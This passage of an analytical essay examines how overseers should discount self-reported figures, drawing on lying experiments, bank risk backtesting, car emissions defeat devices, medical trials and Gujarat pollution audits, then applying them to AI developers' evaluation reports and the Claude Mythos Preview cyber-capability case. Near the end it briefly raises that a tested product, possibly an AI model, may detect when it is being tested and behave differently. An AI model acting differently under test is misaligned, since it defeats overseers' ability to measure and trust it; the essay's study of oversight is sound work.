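That average could come from a few people telling the largest possible lie or from more people telling smaller ones, and a reader should treat the reports differently in each case. If a quarter of the participants always report 6 and everyone else tells the truth, the true number behind a reported 6 averages 4.3, and a reported 5 can be taken at face value. If instead 31% of participants lie, reporting 5 or 6 with equal probability, the group gains just as much, but the true number averages about 4.6 behind a reported 6 and about 4.1 behind a reported 5. When liars sometimes avoid the top of the scale, the top figure becomes more credible and the figure just below it much less so. An overseer who becomes suspicious only at 100% would miss developers that report 98% to avoid looking dishonest.

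According to *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders*, the explanations that survived testing combine a personal cost of lying with a wish to seem honest. An experiment by De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) separately supports the first part. Senders could either send free messages or give up money to show that they meant what they said, and Kartik's model of lying costs fitted the results best. Senders mostly used free messages, but when their interests diverged further from the receivers', communication through these messages tended to break down and senders with high values started giving up money to be believed.

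Honest people can report less accurately because they want to seem honest. *How Scrutinizing Honest Managers Encourages Earnings Management*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an experiment in which participants playing managers reported a company's earnings to participants playing investors. When earnings exactly matched expectations, a significant proportion of managers reported a different figure, though they gained no money by it. They did this most when investors could see and identify them, presumably because a result exactly on target looks manipulated. Similarly, a developer whose model really scores one point below a danger threshold might report a lower score to avoid suspicion.

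A third reason to stop short of the largest lie is that the liar expects not to be believed. In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022), 212 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, played a game with a box of red and blue marbles. Both players could see the mix in the box. The sender drew ten marbles in secret and reported how many were red, and the receiver either accepted the report or called it a lie. In one version, the sender earned a point for each red marble in an accepted report, and the receiver earned a point for each blue one. A sender caught lying lost 5 points and the receiver gained 5. A receiver who accused an honest sender lost 5 points. Participants played 100 rounds against a computer that they believed was another person, switching roles after each round.

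Senders lied less when the truth already favoured them. For each additional red marble they drew, the odds that they lied fell by about a quarter. Their false reports were also higher when the box held a larger share of red marbles. When a sender had drawn five red marbles, the average false report was 4.8 if 20% of the marbles in the box were red, 5.5 if half were, and 6.3 if 80% were. These averages are rough. An exaggerated report would be at least six, so an average of 5.5 means that some false reports were below five, and the researchers could not separate slips from deliberate lies. Draws of five were also rare in the 20% and 80% boxes, so the averages for those boxes depend partly on a line fitted to other draws. But the reports rose with the share of red marbles in the same way when senders earned points for blue, and the models of lying that leave out the receiver did not predict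 this.

In a second experiment, with 258 participants, the sender saw the whole box but the receiver saw only part of it through a window. The window could show mostly red marbles when most of the marbles in the box were blue. Oey and colleagues report that senders adapted their lies to what the receiver believed, even when the senders knew that belief was wrong.

*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) found something similar with real beliefs. Senders who earned more when receivers rated them as truthful tailored their messages to what the receivers already believed. When they could not see those beliefs, they appear to have guessed them from the receivers' political party. Senders without this reward adjusted very little, and most rarely or never sent a false message.

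An overseer needs to know which of these reasons applies. If conscience stops people from making the largest claims, the restraint should last as long as the same people are making the claims. If they fear being disbelieved, it lasts only while the claim seems implausible. A false claim of 95% on a hard programming test would have drawn ridicule when the best models scored 30%, but would attract little notice once several had passed 90%. An overseer who finds that developers rarely inflate results to the top of the scale one year should therefore not rely on that the next year.

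A developer who deliberately exaggerates is more likely to report a score that is good but believable than one that astonishes readers, whereas a broken test can produce any score. When a capability score is far above what anyone expected, an overseer should therefore suspect an error in the test before a lie, unless the developer had reason to think she would expect such a score.

### Calling a report a lie and misjudging the truth behind it

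Receivers in the marble game were more likely to call a high report a lie when the sender gained from red marbles. The rules of the game justified much of this disbelief. Participants aimed to win by as many points as possible. Suppose the sender reports ten red marbles. If the receiver accepts, she gets nothing and ends the round 10 points behind. If she calls it a lie, she ends 10 points ahead if she is right and 15 behind if she is wrong. Compared with accepting, she risks 5 points to gain 20, so she should reject the report if the chance that it is false is above 20%.

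If the receiver accepts a report of two red marbles, she is 6 points ahead. If she rejects it, she is 10 ahead if the report was false and 1 ahead if it was true. She risks 5 points to gain 4, so she should reject only if the chance of a lie is more than 56%. A receiver who thought that every report had a 40% chance of being false should accept a report of two and reject a report of ten. She would reject larger reports more often even though she was no more suspicious of them.

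Oey and colleagues summarise receivers' behaviour by the report they were most likely to accept.

| Red marbles in the box | Average honest draw | Most accepted report when the sender gains from red | Most accepted report when the sender gains from blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 8 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

Receivers took account of both the box and the sender's interest. When the box had 80% red marbles and the sender gained from red, they most readily accepted a report of about 4.6, although a sender would draw five or fewer red marbles only about 3% of the time. They accepted such low reports because doing so lost them little, and can hardly have thought that four or five was the report most likely to be true. The experiment didn't measure how many red marbles receivers thought the sender had drawn, so it can't show whether they discounted high reports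 too much.

The same distinction applies to overseers. Suppose a developer reports that a model solves 95% of a set of tasks, and one overseer is nearly certain that the developer chose the best of several runs, which added about 3 points. She thinks the figure is misleading but discounts it by only about 3 points. Another overseer trusts the developer completely but sees a 10% chance that the test was broken and the model can solve only 20% of the tasks, so he discounts the figure by 7.5 points. If a survey asked both overseers whether they believed the developer, their answers would wrongly suggest that she discounts the figure more than he does.

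We can't tell how much an overseer discounts a developer's figure from her decision to order a second test, since she may order one even when she thinks the figure is probably right. To find out whether she discounts too much, someone would have to record her estimate before each retest and compare it with the result over many cases.

### Experiments in which readers trust too much

Many experiments use messages that are free to send. Theory predicts that such messages will convey little or nothing when the sender's and receiver's interests conflict. Experimenters have repeatedly found that senders reveal more than the theory predicts, according to Albertazzi and colleagues' review of earlier work. A receiver who applied the theory strictly in these games would discard useful information.

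Receivers often believe favourable messages even when many senders deceive. In *Do Liars Believe?* (Sheremeta and Shields, 2012), 60% of senders sent a favourable message when the facts were unfavourable, yet 67% of receivers who got a favourable message invested. Investing may be reasonable even with this much deception. If good and bad states were equally likely, and senders always sent the favourable message in good states, a favourable message would be true 62.5% of the time. Whether to invest would then depend on what the receiver stood to win or lose.

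The evidence that receivers are credulous is stronger when senders compete. *Trust Me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2022) compared senders who had a receiver to themselves with senders who competed for one, in a game that included costs for lying and deceiving. Senders lied far more when they competed, and receivers failed to notice. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, the published version found that competition made receivers more credulous.

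Albertazzi and colleagues got a different result when they added a second sender to their own game. Both senders reported on the same number, but one wanted the decision-maker to guess "positive" and the other wanted "negative". Decision-makers were right 95% of the time when the two reports had the same sign and 49% of the time when they conflicted. Overall accuracy was 74%, barely higher than with one sender, while the two senders together spent twice as much on lying.

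Developers competing for customers are more like the sellers in Agranov and colleagues' experiment, because each reports on its own model. An overseer who has read six launch announcements with scores above 90% may find the seventh unremarkable, even though all seven companies had the same reason to exaggerate.

Readers can also be too trusting about what a sender leaves out. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin that Albertazzi and colleagues describe, senders could either report the truth or say nothing. In theory, the senders with the best results should report them. This makes silence look worse, so those with the next-best results should report too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. In the experiment, however, some results remained hidden, which can happen only if silence is safer for the sender than it should be. When a developer publishes results from the easy version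 of a test and says nothing about the hard one, an overseer should ask for the hard one before deciding how much to discount the score she has.

### Which findings apply to developers

A student in these experiments decides alone whether to lie, whereas a developer's figure passes through testers, managers, lawyers and publicists, any of whom might object to an invented score. But each of them can also make a small favourable choice, such as using a better prompt or dropping a task, without feeling that they are lying. The restraint students showed in the die experiments may therefore keep a company from fabricating results but not from publishing a misleading report.

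*Deceptive Communication* found that senders with a conflict of interest preferred evading the truth to lying directly, especially if they could tell part of the truth. AI developers' reports of their own evaluations show the same pattern. The scores are mostly accurate, but the benchmarks sometimes favour the developer's model. Companies probably prefer evasion at least as strongly as the students in the study did, because legal departments care about the difference between a false statement and an incomplete one.

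Laboratory stakes are small. A sender in Trento could win 8 euros by persuading the decision-maker, while a developer may have billions of dollars at stake in a release. *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* describes some experiments in which participants lied less when their own gain was small compared with the other player's loss. For a safeguard figure, this could mean either more or less lying, since both the developer's gain and the possible harm to others are large.

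Aversion to lying may also weaken over time. Minozzi and Woon (2012), in *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, studied senders who competed to influence a receiver. With repeated play, competition appeared to displace the senders' initial aversion to lying, and they came to exaggerate persistently. A company that has issued model reports for several years in a crowded market is more like these senders at the end of the experiment than at the start.

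A developer's concern for its reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, an experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), reporters with private information sent a message to an evaluator, who later saw what had happened and judged how well informed they had been. Misreporting was pervasive, even where telling the truth could have been an equilibrium. An expert who wants to seem well informed may move a surprising result closer to what others expect. Evaluation teams therefore have a non-commercial motive to tone down an extreme danger score.

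How far the laboratory results apply depends partly on whether claims can be checked. Oey and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and others (2018) in which people lied less when others could verify the truth. *Financial Reporting Regulation in the Laboratory* found that a tight limit on manipulating earnings and the possibility of an audit made reports more informative, but a weak limit made them worse. Both findings give an overseer more reason to expect developers to show restraint when they report results on public benchmarks than when they report private tests before release.

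### Which findings apply to overseers

Receivers in the marble game doubted high reports when the sender gained from a high number, and low reports when the sender gained from a low one. Overseers would probably do the same, since they would only need to know which result the developer wants. This suggests that people can learn to suspect a low danger score as easily as a high capability score. But the participants could see the sender's payoffs. An overseer who thinks of a danger score as an admission may not notice that the developer gains from a low one.

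Receivers need feedback to improve. In Trento, receivers saw the true number after every round, and their earnings rose by about 1.4 points a round across both versions of the game. Over 30 rounds, this is equivalent to about ten more correct guesses per hundred. Receivers in the marble game saw only a running score every fifth trial, were not told which reports had been false, and showed no improvement over 100 trials. An overseer can learn to interpret capability scores from outsiders' measurements, but she could read safeguard figures for years without learning whether she discounts them too much.

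She also has more information than the students, who had only one number from the sender. She can read the test's settings, look at sample answers and ask how many runs there were. Her expertise should help with errors and selection, which leave traces in these details. But if her expectations are out of date, they can mislead her, like a window that shows a receiver mostly blue marbles when most of the box is red.

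The students in Trento doubted reports that went against the sender's interest, and it is less clear whether an overseer would do the same. An official who studies a filing for a week won't repeat the students' mistake if it came from inattention. But if the students made it because they distrusted senders in general, she might make it too, and so underrate a developer's warning about its own model.

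These experiments give an overseer little reason to think that she generally discounts high reports too much, or that developers make the largest claims too rarely. So she shouldn't add a few points back to every extreme figure to correct for her own supposed bias. She has better grounds for giving some credit to favourable claims that outsiders can easily check, and for asking what a developer left out.

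## How other regulators treat figures reported by the firms they oversee

Bank supervisors, vehicle regulators and medical reviewers also have to act on figures from people who benefit if the figures are believed. Some have written rules for how much to correct these figures, and later events or repeat measurements show where the corrections were wrong.

### Multiplying a bank's own estimate of its risk

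Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital to absorb losses, and those that take more risk must hold more. Large banks estimate this risk themselves as value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A low estimate lets the bank hold less capital, so value at risk resembles a developer's danger score, which an overseer has to correct upwards.

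Under the Basel rules, an agreement among bank supervisors from many countries, a bank scales its one-day value at risk up to ten days and multiplies it by at least three. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) makes the multiplier depend on the bank's record. Supervisors count the days, out of the latest 250 trading days, when the bank lost more than its value at risk. An accurate risk model produces 2.5 such days on average.

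| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate risk model has at least this many | Chance that a model covering only 97% of days has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 23.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 52.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 66.3% |
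| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | Under 0.1% | 77.9% |

The Committee rejected a single cut-off because no number of exceptions separates good risk models from bad ones. A cut-off at five would wrongly reject about one accurate model in nine and still miss 44% of the models that cover 98% of days instead of 99%. The multiplier therefore rises in steps in the yellow zone, where a bank can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic.

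Each increase in the multiplier is based on the likely error in the bank's figure. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the figure covers 98% of days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a figure that covers 99% of days is about 1.14 times as large, so the multiplier rises from 3 to roughly 3.4. The same calculation for ten exceptions gives 4.0. The Committee also allowed for the possibility that large losses are more common than a normal distribution implies.

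Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, put the highest one-day value at risk of the Swiss bank UBS between 2002 and 2013 at $447 million, or about $1.41 billion over ten days. UBS would need $4.24 billion of capital against that risk with a multiplier of three, and $5.66 billion with a multiplier of four. In its worst quarter it had 25 exceptions. Even if it had none in the rest of that year, its losses stayed within its reported value at risk on only 90% of days, which would imply a multiplier of about 5.4 under the Committee's method. Because the scale stops at four, it corrects too little in the most extreme cases, though supervisors can also forbid a bank to use its risk model.

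The multiplier also doesn't penalize a bank for holding too little capital before the exceptions accumulated. Suppose a bank's true ten-day figure is $1,000 million and it reports $800 million. If its results are normally distributed, it will have about eight exceptions a year, which raises its multiplier to 3.75. It must then hold 3.75 × 800 = $3,000 million, the same amount as if it had reported accurately. But until supervisors have counted the exceptions, it holds only $2,400 million.

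### When banks understated their risk

Banks short of capital gain most from such a delay, and Begley and colleagues tested whether these banks understate their risk more. They collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. A bank that takes more risk but reports it accurately should have a higher value at risk and no more exceptions than before.

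The researchers compared each bank with itself at other times and removed whatever affected all the banks in a given quarter, so neither a bank's permanently poor modelling nor a general market crash can explain the result. To test whether banks' risk models had just happened to fail as their capital ran down, Begley and colleagues looked at banks close to the line between the green and yellow zones. Those just over it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just under it. Banks over the line already faced much of the extra scrutiny, so they had less to lose from another exception. Their risk models may also have been somewhat worse, but probably not by enough to explain a fivefold difference.

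Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, also found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. They compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower, using loans that several banks shared, so they did not have to wait for losses.

These results give an overseer a reason to vary her discount with the developer's circumstances. A company that needs a release to raise money has more to gain from a low danger score than it did before it needed the money, even if its staff and methods are the same. Begley and colleagues also found that understatement was worst when the whole financial sector was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed accurate figures.

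The banks' risk figures seem to have been too high in calm years. From 2002 to 2006 the banks averaged 0.09 exceptions each per quarter, when accurate figures would have produced about 0.63. If daily results were normally distributed, the reported risks were roughly 28% too high, either because the banks were cautious or because markets were quieter than the banks' data suggested. The lowest multiplier in the Basel table is three, so the table doesn't correct figures that are too high.

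Supervisors have kept the basic scheme. A later market-risk standard from the Bank for International Settlements still has three zones, with amber in place of yellow. The Basel Committee has also added an output floor to a bank's total requirements. A bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which supervisors base its capital, can't fall below 72.5% of the total that standard formulas give, regardless of what the bank calculates with its own models.

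Suppose the formulas give $100 billion. A bank whose models give $80 billion can use that figure, but one whose models give $60 billion has to use $72.5 billion. The floor doesn't change moderate claims, and a bank gains nothing by reporting a figure below it. This removes the incentive to report $60 billion falsely, but it also treats a bank with unusually safe assets as if it had exaggerated. Unlike the multiplier, the floor doesn't relax when the bank's record is good.

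### Cars that passed in the laboratory

European regulators used to approve cars on the basis of a laboratory test with a fixed sequence of speeds. Many diesel cars that passed it emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because manufacturers tuned their cars to the test conditions. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had gone further and installed a defeat device, software that reduced emissions only when it detected the test. Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would not have revealed the problem, because the cars would have passed again.

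The European Union then added road tests using portable instruments. It multiplied the laboratory limit by a conformity factor to allow for the instruments' errors and give manufacturers time to adapt. If the limit is 80 milligrams per kilometre and the factor is 2, for example, a car can emit up to 160 milligrams per kilometre on the road and still pass.

An allowance of this kind favours the manufacturer, and it is too generous if it exceeds the likely measurement error. If the instruments never read more than 30% too high, a car could emit 1.5 times the limit and still be certain to pass, because the highest possible reading would be 1.95 times the limit. The EU later tightened the factor. An overseer who excuses a developer's missed threshold because tests are noisy should likewise know how noisy they are. Otherwise, the developer can treat the allowance as part of the limit.

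### Very large effects in medicine

In medicine, an extreme figure is often a trial result in which a treatment appears to work extremely well. Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, studied trials in which the odds of an outcome differed at least fivefold between treated and untreated patients. They searched a database of more than 3,000 reviews of medical evidence, according to Stanford Medicine's *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong* (2012). They then randomly selected 500 of the topics in which a trial had found an effect this large and studied them more closely.

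The Los Angeles Times' *Striking study results, little reliability* (2012) reports that adding the results of other trials reduced very large treatment effects in at least 90% of cases. In 46 of the 500 topics, or 9.2%, the combined evidence still showed a very large effect with strong statistical support, and none of the 46 concerned deaths. The other 454 treatments may still be useful, because an effect that shrinks from sevenfold to threefold can still matter a great deal to patients.

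Most of the striking results came from small trials, typically with fewer than 100 patients and fewer than 20 who had the outcome. Suppose 15 of 45 untreated patients fall ill and only 3 of 45 treated ones do. The odds of illness are then 7 times higher without treatment. If 3 more treated patients had fallen ill, the odds would have been only 3.25 times higher. A reader who notices only the trials with the largest effects will mostly see trials in which chance enlarged the effect, so she should shrink those effects as she would a noisy benchmark score.

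Small trials also overstate benefits even when nobody has picked out the extreme results. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* compared small and large trials of the same treatments. Odds ratios in the small trials were on average 0.85 times those in the large ones, and 0.81 times when the small trial was published before the first large one. If a large trial found that a drug reduced the odds of death by 10%, small trials would typically have suggested a reduction of about 24%, and the earliest ones about 27%.

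### Why a large effect can also justify more confidence

Many writers of medical guidelines rate evidence with the GRADE system, which seems to give the opposite advice. Reviewers using GRADE normally have low confidence in observational studies, which compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who didn't. But reviewers may raise their confidence if the effect is large (the risk differs by a factor of two to five), and raise it further if the factor is above five.

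The main danger in studies that compare treated and untreated patients is a hidden difference between the two groups, but such a difference can account for only a limited effect. Suppose being older doubles the risk of death. Even if all the untreated patients were old and all the treated ones young, a useless treatment would appear only to halve the risk. If the treated patients' risk is a tenth of the others', age can't be the whole explanation.

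The two findings are compatible because one concerns chance and the other concerns hidden differences between the groups. Chance can easily produce a fivefold difference among 90 patients but rarely does among 90,000. A hidden difference is just as misleading in a large study as in a small one, but it is less likely to explain a very large effect than a modest one. GRADE's rule also concerns whether the treatment works, while Pereira and colleagues studied how much of the effect remained. So a reader can become more confident that a treatment works and still lower her estimate of how well it works.

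An overseer can apply this reasoning by estimating how much each suspected error could add to a developer's figure. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks and its predecessor solved 5%. If favourable prompts and picking the best run could add at most 15 points, the new model would still score at least 45% without them, so it must be much better. But leaked answers could account for the whole jump, so the overseer has to rule them out separately. This reasoning gives little support to a report of no safeguard failures, because leaving one class of attack out of the tests could hide every failure.

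### What happened when someone rechecked the auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They kept the old system for about half of the 473 plants in the experiment and changed it for the rest.

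Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke. Independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Like the senders who understate only as much as they need to, the auditors mostly chose figures that complied without attracting attention. Some plants were far cleaner than their audits claimed, probably because writing down a passing figure was cheaper than measuring. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

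In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a few weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met a limit. The changes cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately for the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator could see their true readings. The researchers tentatively estimate that the changes cost $1,300 per plant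 and brought benefits of $7,300.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors and engineers would eventually collude.

Before the experiment, the regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Reports of compliance were indeed nearly useless. The auditors reported that 84% of readings were within the limits, but the engineers found that 56% were, so a report of compliance was correct at most 66% of the time. Under the new system, the maximum was 92%.

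The regulator was wrong to ignore reports of violations along with reports of compliance. Even under the old system, auditors reported a violation in about 16% of readings, against the interest of the plants that paid them. If auditors never invented a violation, they reported about a third of the real ones. Likewise, an overseer who stops reading developers' danger assessments because the reassuring ones are unreliable would miss the alarming ones.

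### Mistakes of trust and mistakes of disbelief

All these corrections depend on someone measuring again or seeing what happened later, except for the output floor, which compares a bank's models with a formula.

| Field | What checks the figure | Mistake of trust | Mistake of disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank multiplier | Daily trading losses | Understated risk when capital was short | Higher multiplier for about one accurate risk model in nine each year |
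| Bank output floor | Standard formulas | Exaggeration that stays above the floor | Extra capital for banks with unusually safe assets |
| Car emissions | Road tests | Approval of cars that were clean only in the laboratory | None well documented |
| Medical trials | Later, larger trials | Early belief in very large effects | Dismissal of the few very large effects that last |
| Gujarat audits | Repeat measurements | Little, since the regulator already distrusted the audits | Neglect of true reports of violations |

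The best-documented mistakes come from trusting reported figures, but mistakes that come from disbelieving them are much harder to observe. A bank that understated its risk eventually has losses that everyone can see, whereas a bank that holds too much capital makes somewhat fewer loans, and nobody can identify the businesses that would have borrowed the money. If doctors dismiss a promising small trial and nobody runs a larger one, they never find out whether they were wrong. Pereira and colleagues found one treatment with a large, well-supported effect on deaths, which oxygenates the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure outside the body. A rule of ignoring every very large effect would have excluded that treatment.

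Suppose an overseer reads 100 reports of excellent safeguards, of which 80 are accurate and 20 inflated. She believes 60 of them and allows those models to be released. Six of these reports turn out to be inflated, and each leads to an incident. She disbelieves the other 40 and blocks those models, although 26 of the reports were accurate. At the end of the year she can count the 6 reports she wrongly believed, but not the 26 she wrongly disbelieved. If she learns only from the mistakes she sees, she will become more sceptical each year, even though most of her mistakes came from being too sceptical.

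Bank supervisors avoid part of this problem because a bank keeps trading whether or not they believe its figure. The near absence of exceptions from 2002 to 2006 therefore left a record showing that banks' figures were too cautious. An overseer of AI developers could build a similar record by retesting some of the models whose reports she disbelieved.

### Conditions that AI evaluation lacks

Bank supervisors get 250 results a year for each bank and still can't reliably tell a figure that covers 99% of days from one that covers 98%. A developer may make only a few comparable claims in a year. Suppose it makes 20 forecasts and says each has a 99% chance of holding. If the true figure is 95%, there is still a 36% chance that all 20 hold. If the true figure is 99%, there is an 18% chance that at least one fails. An overseer could need many years to tell which figure is right, and by then the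 developer would have changed its methods.

Trading losses are also easy to count, since a bank records its profit or loss in dollars every day. Nobody has a complete record of successful attacks on an AI safeguard. An attacker who gets dangerous help has good reason to hide it, and people can disagree about whether a partial answer counts as a failure. A year without a known incident therefore supports a developer's figure much less than a year without an exception supports a bank's.

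Repeat measurements could make up for some of this. In Gujarat, however, the engineers could enter the plant, knew exactly what to measure and chose their visits at random. AI testing institutes depend on voluntary access, and the published repeats of developers' tests cover only capability scores. The road tests for cars show that a second measurement must sometimes use different conditions, particularly if the product can detect when it is being tested.

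AI evaluation has one advantage over these fields, which is that a developer can preserve the exact version of a model that it tested, along with its safeguards and settings, and give an outsider the same one months later. With that access, an overseer could attribute a gap between two scores to the tests or to chance rather than to a change in the model. By contrast, a plant's emissions change from day to day, so a difference between two readings may reflect a real change in emissions.

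## How officials and experts have received extreme AI claims

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. American officials met the heads of large banks about it the same day, before the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had published its own test of the model. The case therefore lets readers roughly separate what officials did on the developer's word from what they did once they had an independent measurement.

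### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's evidence. In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic also ran its models on about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs and graded the worst crash they could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got as far as the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten targets, which means it took full control of what the program did next.

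Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of other serious flaws. Over 99% of them were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that withholding the details makes some of their claims difficult to verify. As partial evidence, they report that professional security reviewers checked 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. If the remaining reports are as good, Anthropic has found over a thousand more flaws of the highest severity. But it sends reviewers the bugs that look most severe, so the 198 may not be typical.

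For some of the secret findings, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the document describing the flaw. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the document existed in April. This method stops a developer from writing its evidence afterwards, and a failure to release a document will be conspicuous. Until the release, though, an overseer can't tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw is real.

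Carlini and colleagues also disclosed how many runs it took to get a result. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but Anthropic had made a thousand runs, for just under $20,000 in all, and could not have known in advance which one would succeed. A reader who saw only the $50 figure would underestimate the cost of finding such a flaw by a factor of several hundred, although the other runs produced several dozen further findings.

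### What officials did before an independent test

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in bank CEOs to make sure they knew of the risk from Anthropic's Mythos model and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks three days later. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reports that the Bank of England planned similar talks and that Wall Street banks had begun testing Mythos themselves.

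The American officials had more information than a blog post, since Anthropic said it had discussed the model's hacking abilities with the government before the announcement. It had also limited access to a small group of companies. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". The delay presumably cost Anthropic sales but also brought it a lot of publicity.

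The Treasury and the Federal Reserve took Anthropic's warning seriously even though the government had reasons to doubt the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were fighting over the label in court. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the idea that officials dismiss alarming reports from companies they distrust.

Calling the meeting doesn't show that the officials fully believed the claim. Many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for another event, so the meeting was easy to arrange. Suppose that the meeting and the security work it prompted cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of losses if the claim was right. That spending would be worthwhile if the claim had more than a 1% chance of being right. Officials should therefore have called the meeting whether they gave the claim a 10% chance or a 90% chance.

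### What AISI's tests added

About a week after the announcement, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones. It solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Kimi K3 later finished the same simulation once in ten attempts.

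Going from 16 steps to 22 is a 38% increase, while Anthropic's Firefox experiment showed roughly a 90-fold improvement over the same predecessor. Both figures can be accurate, because an attack works only if every part of it works. If an attack has ten steps, a model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time will complete the attack in 0.6% of attempts, while a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete it in 60%. The second model is about 1.6 times as reliable at each step but a hundred times as likely to complete the attack. An overseer worried about attacks should care more about the chance of completing one, but shouldn't expect every other skill to have improved a hundredfold.

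The April version's three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's May results for a newer version of the model, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good and their nine combined successes were split by chance, the newer one would get at least six about 18% of the time. A second simulation provides better evidence of progress, because the April version could not finish it and the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts.

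AISI warned that its April result could overstate or understate the model's ability. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. But the model was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so it would probably have done better with more computing.

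British ministers waited for this test before writing to business leaders on April 15. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), repeated AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was substantially more capable at attacking than any model it had previously assessed, but left out the warning about undefended networks. The omission probably did little harm, because the ministers asked companies for basic measures that officials had recommended for years, such as updating software and keeping backups, and those are worthwhile even against a model that can beat only weak defences. In The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, Oxford professor Ciaran Martin compared the model to a striker who scores freely against teams without a goalkeeper but has yet to face a great one.

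A month later, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority went further. In a joint statement published by the FCA, they said that current models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and were faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. The statement gives no test result for this comparison and makes no exception for well-defended systems. AISI's tests support the claim for some tasks, but the evidence does not support it for every kind of attack.

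### Why experts drew opposite conclusions

Some experts thought officials were overreacting. The Record reports that security technologist Bruce Schneier cautioned against overstating the immediate threat, since similar warnings had accompanied earlier AI tools. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether Anthropic was "just building hype" for a fairly normal improvement.

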